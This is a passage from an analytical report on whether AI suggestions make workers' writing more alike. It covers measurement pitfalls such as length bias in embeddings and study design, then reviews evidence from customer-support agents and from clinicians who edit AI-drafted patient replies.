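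With two texts of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average similarity between high- and low-skill agents of 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. For two texts with those similarities, the calculation is:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.775 and 0.225 | 0.533 | 1.70 |
| 0.61 | 0.805 and 0.195 | 0.493 | 1.64 |

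The Vendi score falls by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 2, a modest change that matches the modest rise in similarity. For two texts, the score only restates their similarity. It is more useful for many texts, because it can distinguish a few groups of very similar texts from an even spread with the same average similarity.

*Measuring Diversity* (2024) shows that the Vendi score can occasionally fall when two items become less similar, although in the example it changes by only about 0.005. Because the highest possible score equals the number of texts, researchers should compare samples of the same size. Errors in measuring the similarity between texts also affect the score, so a poor embedding model will make it unreliable.

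### Variety within and between workers

All of these measures can mix up variety within each person's writing and variety between people. Suppose two offices each have two agents, and in each office half the replies open with an apology and half with thanks. In the first office, both agents alternate between the two openings. In the second, one agent always apologizes and the other always thanks the customer. The effective number of openings is 2 for each office, but the average within an agent is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Dividing the office's figure by the agents' average gives the number of distinct styles among the agents, which is 1 in the first office and 2 in the second.

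A tool that made the second office like the first would make each agent's messages more varied and remove the differences between agents. The office's total variety would stay the same, so a study that pooled all messages would miss the change. Researchers can use embeddings to measure variety within and between workers separately, by averaging the similarity of pairs of messages from the same worker and of pairs from different workers. At the support company, an agent's own chats from different months had an average similarity of 0.67. Two agents whose chats were that similar would differ only about as much as one agent's chats do from month to month.

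*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measures individual style by training a program to recognize authors from their original writing, then testing whether it still recognizes them after an AI assistant has rewritten their messages. If accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, for example, the loss would be 25 percentage points. A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the authors write more alike, because the assistant could give each of them a new but equally distinct style. If the program still couldn't tell them apart after being retrained on the rewritten messages, that would be much stronger evidence that their styles had converged.

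### What else can change the score

A change in message length can be mistaken for convergence. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. Liu had found in an earlier study that after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, conservatives' comments were more alike than their previous trend predicted. But the embedding model used to measure similarity gave longer comments higher scores, whatever they were about. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which lowered their scores. When the comments stopped getting shorter, the scores stopped falling, and this break in the trend looked like an effect of AI.

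Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words, an increase eight times the size of the supposed AI effect. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis, they still found 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

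A workplace tool can easily change the length of what people write. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, one prompt made the essays longer and the other two made them shorter. *Generative AI in Action* reports that customers at Alibaba wrote shorter and simpler messages when agents had AI suggestions, so embeddings of whole conversations would also reflect the customers' changes. Researchers should compare the agents' messages within bands of similar length and repeat Liu and Shu's substitution test, which requires no new embeddings.

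A change in topics can also make messages look more alike. When a payroll program fails, every agent writes about payroll. Liu and Shu found that similarity across different discussions rose in the week of a major political event and returned to normal by the sixth week. Similarity among comments in the same discussion didn't rise, which suggests that people were discussing the same subject but not wording their comments more alike. Comparing chats on the same topic helps, but only if the chats are labeled correctly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had three people label 100 support chats by topic, and all three agreed on only 30.

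Staff turnover can also make a workforce sound more alike without changing how anyone writes, for instance when new recruits have all had the same training. In the conservative forum Liu and Shu studied, people who joined after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments. Industry estimates put yearly turnover at contact centres at 60%, so their staff may change nearly as fast. Following the same workers over time removes this effect but creates another problem if the tool influences who stays. At the support company, new agents with the tool were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave, although managers may have given it to agents they expected to stay.

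What counts as a high similarity score depends on the embedding model. Random pairs of comments in Liu and Shu's data had an average similarity of 0.924 with one model, 0.520 with a second and 0.111 with a third. The second and third were both trained to compare sentences, but the second's scores rose sharply with comment length, while the third's barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a model trained to compare sentences, which gives a similarity of 0.68 between a request for help with logging in and a question about why a login has failed. Researchers should report the score for random pairs and repeat the analysis with several models.

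Corrections need checking as well. One common method subtracts the average embedding from every text and rescales the results to equal length. Liu and Shu applied it to an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received AI ideas for short stories. The correction reversed a real effect, making the assisted stories look more varied. Without it, the assisted stories were more alike with all three embedding models, including the one most distorted by length. The uncorrected comparison worked mainly because Doshi and Hauser had assigned the ideas at random, so the groups differed little except in the help they received.

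### A sound workplace study

The best workplace study would likewise randomly assign some workers to get suggestions and others to work without them. Researchers would score the similarity of each group's messages before and after the tool arrived and compare the changes. Suppose average similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.58 among workers with suggestions and from 0.50 to 0.53 among the others. Tax season and product faults affect both groups, so the estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two rises, 0.05. Random assignment doesn't remove the length problem, however. If the tool makes messages longer and the similarity score increases with length, the added length will raise the score only in the group with suggestions.

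An employer that wants everyone to have the tool can introduce it in stages and compare workers who have it with those still waiting. The support company did this because it had few trainers and a limited budget. The average share of a team's agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. But managers chose who went first, and the agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had the tool, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. Such a comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Choosing the order by lottery would make that much more likely.

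Workers without the tool may still pick up its phrases from colleagues, which would make the measured effect too small. Assigning access by team or office reduces this risk but leaves fewer independent units to compare. At Alibaba, which assigned access agent by agent, 84% of official agents worked entirely from home, so they probably overheard little of their colleagues' wording.

Having access to suggestions also has a different effect from using them. The Alibaba researchers estimated both effects for outcomes such as chat speed. If 40% of agents with access use the tool, and access affects only those who use it, dividing the effect of access by 0.4 gives a rough estimate of the effect on users. That calculation doesn't work for similarity, which is measured between pairs of messages. If 40% of messages contain suggested wording, both messages contain it in only about 16% of pairs. Workers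 may also repeat the tool's phrases in messages for which they had no suggestion. It is therefore safer to report the effect of access as the main result, and to give separate figures for pairs in which both, one or neither of the messages used a suggestion.

Comparing agents in pairs creates another statistical problem. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and each agent belongs to 99 of them, so one agent with an unusual style affects 99 scores. Treating the pairs as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow found this mistake in research on pairs of countries (*Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, 2021). The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were on average about half as large as they should have been. But 67% of the statistically significant findings remained significant after correction.

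*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) provides a correction that allows for links between any two pairs that share a member. In speed-dating data, it gave larger standard errors than treating the pairs as independent. These standard errors were close to those from a simpler correction that allowed only for links between pairs with the same woman, because each woman met at most 22 men. The full correction should matter more when researchers compare every agent with every other. If access to the tool was random, researchers can instead use a simpler check: shuffle the labels "tool" and "no tool" among the agents thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real one.

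### What an employer would have to keep

Researchers can't run such a study afterwards unless the employer has kept the right data:

| Record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| List of who received access, when and by what method | To identify the comparison group |
| Several months of messages from before the tool | To measure earlier similarity and trends |
| Every suggestion shown, including ignored ones | To measure adherence |
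| Every message sent, and whether the worker typed it, chose a stock reply or edited a suggestion | To trace where the wording came from |
| Model version, settings and hidden instructions | To notice when the tool itself changes |
| A code for each worker, with team, location, start date and leaving date | To calculate errors by worker and allow for turnover |
| The customer's messages and the topic | To compare similar cases |
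| Times when the tool was unavailable | To see how workers write without it |

Researchers can't always identify the control group, even when a trial was randomized. The support company ran a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no information on which agents were the controls. They had to compare the pilot's users with all the other agents who lacked the tool, so they lost much of the benefit of randomization.

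Adherence is also hard to interpret on its own. The support tool's makers counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, but some agents would have typed "Happy to help" anyway. To estimate how often this happens, an employer could have the software generate suggestions for the comparison group without displaying them. If those agents' messages matched the hidden suggestions 15% of the time, and the messages of agents who saw suggestions matched 38% of the time, the tool would account for about 23 of the 38 percentage points.

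Storing this text raises privacy concerns for customers and workers. The support company's transcripts had placeholders where customers had given names, email addresses or Social Security numbers, which protects customers while keeping most of the wording. The employer has to mask messages from before and after the tool arrived in the same way. If it masked only the later ones, identical placeholders would replace different names, and those messages would look more alike even if the workers' wording hadn't changed.

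## What happened when support agents received suggestions

The most detailed evidence on how suggestions affect workers still comes from the software company in Alex's chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but they studied an early tool, based on GPT-3. Most of the agents who received the tool got it in late 2020 and early 2021. Two other experiments with support agents took place in 2021 and early 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's agents may follow suggestions more often than the agents in any of these studies.

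### Faster work, mostly for newer agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom had the tool at some point. They compared how agents' results changed after they received the tool with how results changed among agents without it, adjusting for the month and each agent's experience. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, almost entirely because agents worked faster. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled about 15% more chats per hour. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction scores barely changed.

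Five ways of analysing the tool's staggered rollout gave estimated gains of between 0.22 and 0.58 problems solved per hour. It is therefore much more certain that the tool helped than how large the gain was.

The gains also varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before they received the tool. With it, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no clear gain. New agents who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems with the tool, and their satisfaction scores fell slightly.

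### How closely agents followed the tool

On average, agents sent 38% of suggestions unchanged or nearly unchanged. This share, called adherence, typically ranged from 23% to 50%. The model's wording made up a smaller share of everything agents wrote, because 30% to 40% of chats normally had no suggestions.

Productivity rose more among agents who followed the tool's suggestions more closely in their first month. It rose by about 10% in the fifth of agents who followed them least and by nearly 25% in the fifth who followed them most. The agents who chose to follow suggestions may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that following them caused the gain.

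Agents also followed more suggestions over time. Those who followed fewer than 20% at first increased their rate by more than half within five months, while those who started above 50% stayed there. Agents with over a year of experience began at 30%, compared with 37% for newcomers, but the difference disappeared by the fifth month.

Top agents increased their adherence to the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they gained little speed and the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that when an adequate reply is already on the screen, a skilled agent may see little point in spending time on a better one.

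### How the agents' wording changed

Agents wrote differently once they had the tool. The similarity between an agent's new and earlier chats had held steady at 0.67 before the tool arrived. It then fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores normally vary), so the agents were not simply typing their usual replies faster. Low-skilled agents' wording changed more than that of top agents.

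The chats of the top and bottom fifths of agents also became more alike, with a similarity score of 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. The score without the tool stayed flat over time, so a general trend at the company doesn't explain the difference. Chats by the same agent have a similarity score of 0.67, so the rise covers half the distance from 0.55 to that level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call this analysis "only suggestive", because a change in the topics customers raised could also have made agents' chats look more alike. Another problem is that they recalculated the top and bottom fifths every month for agents without the tool, but fixed them at the date of access for agents with it. A beginner who improved would therefore leave the bottom group if they didn't have the tool, but stay in it if they did. Beginners normally come to write more like experienced colleagues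 as they learn the job, so some of the rise from 0.55 to 0.61 might have happened without any suggestions.

It is also unclear whether the scores include customers' words. The main text describes them as comparing agents' text, but the appendix describes embeddings of conversations between agents and customers. If the scores do include customers' words, a change in what customers wrote could also have raised them. The comparison covers only the top and bottom fifths, so it can't show whether two top agents, or two average ones, became more alike. The company's randomized pilot gave the tool to only 22 agents, too few to settle these questions.

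The pattern is still what we would expect if suggestions made agents' wording more alike. The agents whose wording changed most were those with the most to learn from a model trained on top performers' chats. But the figures don't show how much of the convergence the tool caused.

### Clearer English, or more American English

About 80% of the agents worked in the Philippines, where many people speak English fluently, and their customers were in the US. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini, a Google model, score the agents' side of each chat from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and, separately, on how likely the writer was to be a native speaker of American English. For the second score, they told Gemini to look for American idioms and "adherence to American cultural norms".

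Filipino agents, for example, often ended chats with "have a blessed day". The phrase is grammatical and easy to understand, but Americans don't commonly say it, so it lowered only the agent's second score.

Access to the tool raised both scores by about the same amount:

| Agents | Easy to understand | Sounds like a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| United States | +0.13 | +0.16 |

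Most agents had already scored between about 4.3 and 4.7, so the gains for Filipino agents closed about half the remaining gap to 5. The scoring instructions also included the command of language expected of a highly educated native speaker, so the score probably reflects polish as well as where someone learned English. This may explain why agents in the US also came to sound more "native".

Two people rated 100 chats to check Gemini's scores. Their average for native fluency was 4.22, close to Gemini's 4.29, but the averages could be this close even if the scores for individual chats differed. Gemini might also give higher scores to another language model's phrasing because that phrasing is so typical, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is.

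Agents' writing probably did become clearer, which helps when a customer is trying to fix a payroll error. Customers' messages became noticeably more positive after agents received the tool, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Clearer English may have contributed, but the tool also made agents faster and gave them links to technical documents. In the company's surveys, customers were no more satisfied than before.

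Suggestions may remove harmless variety. Removing a confusing sentence helps the customer, but replacing "have a blessed day" with "have a great day" makes the message no clearer and removes a local way of being polite. If support centres in several countries use similar tools, their agents could all lose such expressions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't count how often agents wrote "have a blessed day" before and after the tool arrived, so it's unknown whether this happened.

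*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes the same trade-off in theory. It adapts mathematical models of how people's opinions move towards one another, with writers influencing each other through a shared language model. Shared assistance may make each writer easier to understand while reducing variety across the population. Depending on the assumptions, writers either adopt one common norm or each settle into their own style.

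The support company's results can't separate the two effects, because the tool changed how clear and how American the agents' writing was at the same time. An experiment could separate them by correcting only the errors in some messages, correcting the errors and replacing Filipino expressions in others, and asking customers which messages were easier to follow.

### When the tool stopped working

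The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, for instance, an engineer's test crashed the system, and almost every chat went without suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to find out whether agents had learned from the tool or only depended on it.

Agents' chats took 10% to 15% less time when the tool was working than before they had it, and 15% to 25% less during outages. Agents were little faster in outages one month after gaining access, but clearly faster in outages after three months. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them were generally no faster during outages than before they had the tool.

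It would be strange if an outage sped agents up more than the tool did. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier. The detailed results also show that, among the agents who followed suggestions most closely, chats had already become about three minutes shorter in the period before the tool arrived. Some of their later speedup may have been a continuation of that trend.

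The outages are reasonable evidence that agents didn't become helpless without suggestions. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats lasted, which doesn't show what the agents had retained. One agent might have learned to ask which tax form the customer is using before proposing a solution. Another might have memorized "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" and now type it without thinking. Both would finish sooner, but only the second would show carry-over, the use of model-like wording when no suggestion is on the screen. Researchers could look for carry-over in the company's transcripts by comparing what agents wrote during outages with what the tool usually suggested.

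### A randomized trial at Alibaba

The newest of the three experiments took place on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Generative AI in Action* reports that the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 support agents an assistant built on its own Qwen models. The trial ran for four weeks from January 23, 2024. All the agents had less than a year's experience. They handled chats about refunds, exchanges and shipping fees, which averaged under eight minutes. The assistant wrote one line identifying the customer's problem and another proposing a solution, and the agent could send either with one click.

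Agents in both groups had a searchable library of stock replies and standard procedures to follow, so the trial compared AI suggestions with work that was already partly scripted.

Agents who had the assistant used its wording in 22% of their chats. They sent it unchanged in 17% and edited it in 4%. The share sent unchanged rose during the trial, while the share edited stayed about level. In a survey five months later, two-thirds of the agents who responded said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy. But according to the trial's software logs, agents used it slightly less when they were handling more chats at once, so their impressions of their own habits may be unreliable.

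On average, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Extrapolating to agents who used it in every chat gives an estimated gain of 0.18 points. After 38% of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant didn't change that rate. Agents had to follow the same rules about what they could offer, so they could explain a refund decision faster or more pleasantly but couldn't make a different one.

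The results again varied with how well agents had performed before the trial, this time measured by customer ratings:

| Rating before the trial | Chats in which agents used AI wording | Change in rating among agents with the assistant | Estimated effect of access on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
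| Fourth fifth | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Top fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 |

These figures probably exaggerate both the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so agents averaged roughly 37 ratings each before the trial, few enough that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points. Unlucky agents would tend to improve the next month and lucky ones to decline, with or without AI. The analysis adjusts for each agent and each day, but apparently not for how each fifth would have changed anyway. Another reason for doubt is that the estimates imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.1 points, more than half the distance from the worst possible rating to the best. Luck before the trial doesn't distort the average effect across all agents, because random assignment spread lucky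 and unlucky agents across both groups.

Among the top fifth of agents, access to the assistant raised the share of customers who contacted support again within three days by 0.9 percentage points. Luck is less likely to explain this result than the change in ratings, because the ranking didn't use repeat contacts. These agents' service therefore probably did get worse, but the decline may be smaller than the ratings indicate.

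That decline may have come from divided attention rather than the assistant's wording. Top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, when it was no longer making suggestions. Their customers were also more likely to return within ten minutes. These agents may have used the time they saved to handle more conversations at once and lost track of the first one.

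When agents used the assistant, customers also wrote messages that were about 9% shorter and less varied in vocabulary. They sent fewer pictures and more brief replies, such as "okay" or "thank you". This makes sense if the suggested message states the problem and the customer only has to confirm it. Customers' messages may therefore have become more alike, even though customers saw the suggestions only as messages from agents.

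The trial measures vocabulary only within each chat, so it doesn't show whether agents' messages became more alike. Agents' vocabulary became richer in the opening stage, where the assistant made its suggestions, but this may be partly because their messages there were also almost eight characters longer. The length and vocabulary of their messages didn't clearly change in later stages, so the trial gives no sign that the assistant's style spread to the parts agents wrote themselves, at least within four weeks.

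Alibaba nevertheless has good data for measuring convergence. It has millions of messages from randomly assigned agents, including four weeks from before the trial, and could compare how similar the messages are within each group. The comparison would have to stop when the trial ended, after four weeks, because Alibaba gave the assistant to all agents the next day.

### More empathetic messages

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas looked more directly at tone in an experiment published in *Management Science* in 2026. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes the results for 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. Agents with suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages. The researchers used language models to categorize the messages, and those from agents with suggestions scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the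 largest increase in empathy. These higher averages don't show that the messages became more alike, and the summary doesn't include a measure of their similarity.

This was also an early tool. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the data run from December 2020 to November 2021, and the supplier didn't update its model during that time. The company introduced the tool in stages, and neither agents' experience nor their earlier speed predicted when they received it, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than the software company's. After agents received the tool, customers' mood clearly improved in chats with newer agents, but the improvement with longer-serving agents was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

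The results don't necessarily contradict those from the software company, where the emotional tone of agents' messages hardly changed. That study measured only how positive the messages were, and the agents already scored about 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. An empathetic reply isn't always positive. "That must have been frustrating" shows more understanding than "Great, all done!" but sounds less cheerful.

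Sympathetic wording also had limits. Suggestions noticeably improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription but did little for those with repeat complaints. Agents couldn't fix the problems behind these complaints, such as recurring delivery failures. Customers with repeat complaints are the most likely to receive the same apology twice, though the experiment didn't test whether that mattered. When a chatbot had already failed to help, very fast replies from a human agent made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Wording that resembles a chatbot's could plausibly raise the same suspicion, but this finding is only about reply speed.

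In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied a meal delivery company and found that suggestions improved the reported mood of agents who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker ones, but agents who also worked in other channels felt worse. Zhang and Narayandas think that having AI in chat changed what these agents compared their other work with.

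### Good practice or lost expertise

A gap between novices and experts can narrow because only the novices change or because both groups do. Suppose agents' approaches to a problem lie on a line from 0 to 10, with novices at 2 and experts at 8. If suggestions move only the novices, to 5, the gap halves from 6 to 3 and the experts keep their approach. The gap also halves if suggestions move the novices to 4 and the experts to 7, but then no one works at 8 any more. A rise in a similarity score from 0.55 to 0.61 could reflect either change.

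Most of the evidence supports the first reading, at least for novices. At the software company, low-skilled agents changed their wording more than top agents did and improved their results the most. The differences between topics suggest that they received useful knowledge as well as polished phrases. The tool shortened chats about fairly uncommon problems by 14%, compared with about 11% for the most common ones. If friendlier greetings had saved the time, the benefit would probably have been similar for every topic. Some of this knowledge may have come from the links to technical documents rather than from the suggested wording.

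The evidence that top agents lost valuable methods is weaker. The quality of the best agents' work fell at both the software company and Alibaba, but Alibaba's figures suggest that divided attention was the cause. At the software company, luck could explain part of the decline, because the ranking of agents used the same quality measures that later fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this effect using the number of problems solved per hour, which rose in every skill group, but they don't report the same check for quality.

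None of the three studies tracked what the best agents did differently, such as the questions they asked before proposing a solution. For a direct test, researchers could identify those habits in chats from before the tool and check whether they became rarer as top agents followed its suggestions more often. The researchers could also measure whether top agents became more like each other.

The loss could take longer to appear than any of these studies lasted. If top agents write fewer original replies, later models will have fewer examples to learn from when a new problem arises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for early signs of this by comparing agents who received the tool at different times, and therefore started with different versions of the model. Their first-month gains were similar, which suggests that the model wasn't getting worse. But the rollout took less than a year, and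 the company sells a fairly stable product, so agents needed few new solutions. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask highly skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. That would keep experts' ideas in the tool, but every agent would receive the same ones.

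## How drafted replies change what clinicians tell patients

Alibaba's support agents had to follow the same refund rules whatever the assistant suggested, but clinicians have more freedom in what they recommend. Two competent doctors may answer the same patient differently, choosing between a painkiller, a blood test or a trip to the emergency department. A draft that proposes one of these answers can therefore change the advice a patient receives as well as how it sounds.

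### From the patient's question to the doctor's signature

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical records. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how drafts work at UC San Diego Health, one of the first American health systems to use them. When a patient asks about a refill, a test result, a form or something more general, a language model drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The physician sees the draft with the patient's message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

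A Dutch academic hospital in Groningen uses software from the same supplier, Epic. One model sorts each message into one of four categories, each with its own hidden instructions (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*). The software adds facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and medicines, and GPT-4 writes the draft. During the study, clinicians in all specialties had the same sets of instructions. The temperature was also 0, which removes most random variation, so similar questions from patients with similar charts would tend to produce similar drafts, even for different doctors.

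The message goes out under the doctor's name. In San Diego, the software added that name and, by default, a line stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the doctor, so patients can't use the line to tell a rewritten reply from an untouched one. In Groningen, doctors had to review each draft before they could send it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues argue that the tool falls outside European rules on medical devices because it doesn't support clinical decisions. That is true only if doctors take only wording from the drafts and still make the medical judgments themselves.

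### Six oncologists and the same drafts

An early simulation suggests that doctors adopt content as well as wording from a model's drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues ran it in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and reported it in *The effect of using a large language model* (2024). GPT-4 generated 100 cases, each with a medical history and a question from a patient with cancer, and an oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists first answered the messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they considered them fit to send. Each oncologist handled 26 cases at both stages, so 56 cases had answers from two oncologists and 44 had answers from one.

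The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, while their edited replies averaged 160, close to the drafts' 169. Two other physicians recorded which of ten kinds of content the replies contained, such as an instruction to come in urgently or advice on self-care. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.10 when the oncologists wrote unaided and 0.52 when they used drafts. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from the mix in the drafts, but it clearly differed from the mix in the oncologists' own replies.

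The drafts were also less likely than the oncologists' replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the doctor would do next. They were more likely to offer general education, self-care advice and a backup plan. Chen and colleagues conclude that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

Some of the agreement, however, is built into the design, because both oncologists on a case edited the same draft. Suppose the draft includes a certain kind of content in half of all cases. Each doctor keeps the draft's choice with probability a and otherwise tosses a coin. Both keep it with probability a², in which case they always agree, and the rest of the time they agree by luck half the time. Chance agreement is also one half, so:

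kappa = (a² + (1 − a²)/2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = a²

A kappa of 0.52 requires an *a* of only about 0.72. Two people with no medical knowledge could reach that kappa by leaving most of the draft unchanged.

The increased agreement is still real, and a hospital that gave all its doctors the same drafting tool would produce similar agreement in the replies its patients receive. But the rise in kappa isn't evidence that the drafts helped the oncologists reason their way to a shared view. An experiment could test whether they did by giving two doctors different drafts for the same case. If the doctors' agreement fell back towards 0.10, each had mostly been agreeing with the draft.

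The oncologists also rated how dangerous each draft would be if a doctor sent it unedited. In 11 of 156 ratings, or 7.1%, they saw a risk of severe harm, and in one they saw a risk of death. Some drafts received two ratings, so the 11 ratings may cover fewer than 11 drafts. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or miscommunicated how urgent the problem was. Because the ratings cover unedited drafts, they don't show how many dangerous statements would have reached a patient after editing.

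### Mistakes that survive editing

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such mistakes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

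Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the problem in the reply about the child. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A record that a doctor edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked it.

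Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that they trusted the drafts. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, so careful reading usually found no errors, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have made the physicians less attentive. However, every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing alone. The misspelled medicine is clearer evidence of the drafts' influence, because the mistake started in the draft.

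Doctors may also notice that a draft differs from their own advice and decide to leave it. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They either wrote an answer from scratch, edited a GPT-4o draft directly, or told the model how to revise its draft. When they could edit directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice that they could do so after one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

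The surgeons did correct more obvious errors. One draft included the false claim that cataract surgery doesn't involve a needle in the eye, and both surgeons who received it corrected it. Another included an instruction to fast for six hours, when surgery under local anaesthetic requires only two. The surgeons who discussed the drafts thought they made advice more alike across doctors and patients, though Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how similar the answers were.

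### How much of a draft reaches the patient

In a hospital, unlike in a simulation, clinicians can ignore the drafts, and they have ignored most of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several of live use. Clinicians used 12% of drafts in one study and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, after nurses had joined. They sent only 2.6% of that study's drafts with little or no editing, compared with 38% of suggestions at the American software company. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used.

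The Groningen study shows that counting how often physicians use drafts can overstate how much of the drafts' wording reaches patients. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 physicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in 58% of them. By the measure that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues chose, more than half of the messages that started from a draft kept less than a tenth of it. The other 227, a quarter of all messages sent, stayed very close to the draft and typically shared 86% of its words.

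A quarter may underestimate how often clinicians used the drafts. On a second measure of overlap, the messages below the threshold still typically shared 58% of their drafts' words, compared with 16% for replies that doctors wrote without a draft. Use also varied greatly between departments. About 60% of neurologists' replies passed the threshold, compared with 15% of gastroenterologists', although the neurologists sent only 77 messages. A hospital-wide average could therefore hide a department whose members are starting to write alike.

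In one Groningen exchange, a doctor accepted the facts in a draft reply but changed the advice. According to the draft, norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks, and the patient should send a sample after that. The doctor kept the three-week figure but advised waiting four weeks, and added some sympathy and an offer of further tests.

In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared these volunteers with 70 other physicians who received no drafts. Access to drafts made replies 18% longer and increased physicians' reading time by 22%, but didn't clearly change their writing time. In one example, the draft said it was good news that a patient's knee had improved and mentioned a possible X-ray of the elbow. The physician kept the sentence about the knee but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely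 to show much and that an examination should come first. In another, the physician kept the pleasantries, including a wish for safe travels to Thailand, but rewrote the advice on a drug's dose.

These physicians adopted the drafts' courteous tone but kept their own medical judgment, whereas the Boston oncologists seemed to adopt the content too. Three published examples can't establish how often either happens. The two groups may have differed because the San Diego physicians were writing to real patients, for whom they were responsible and whose history they might remember. The oncologists were writing to invented patients and knew only what was on the page.

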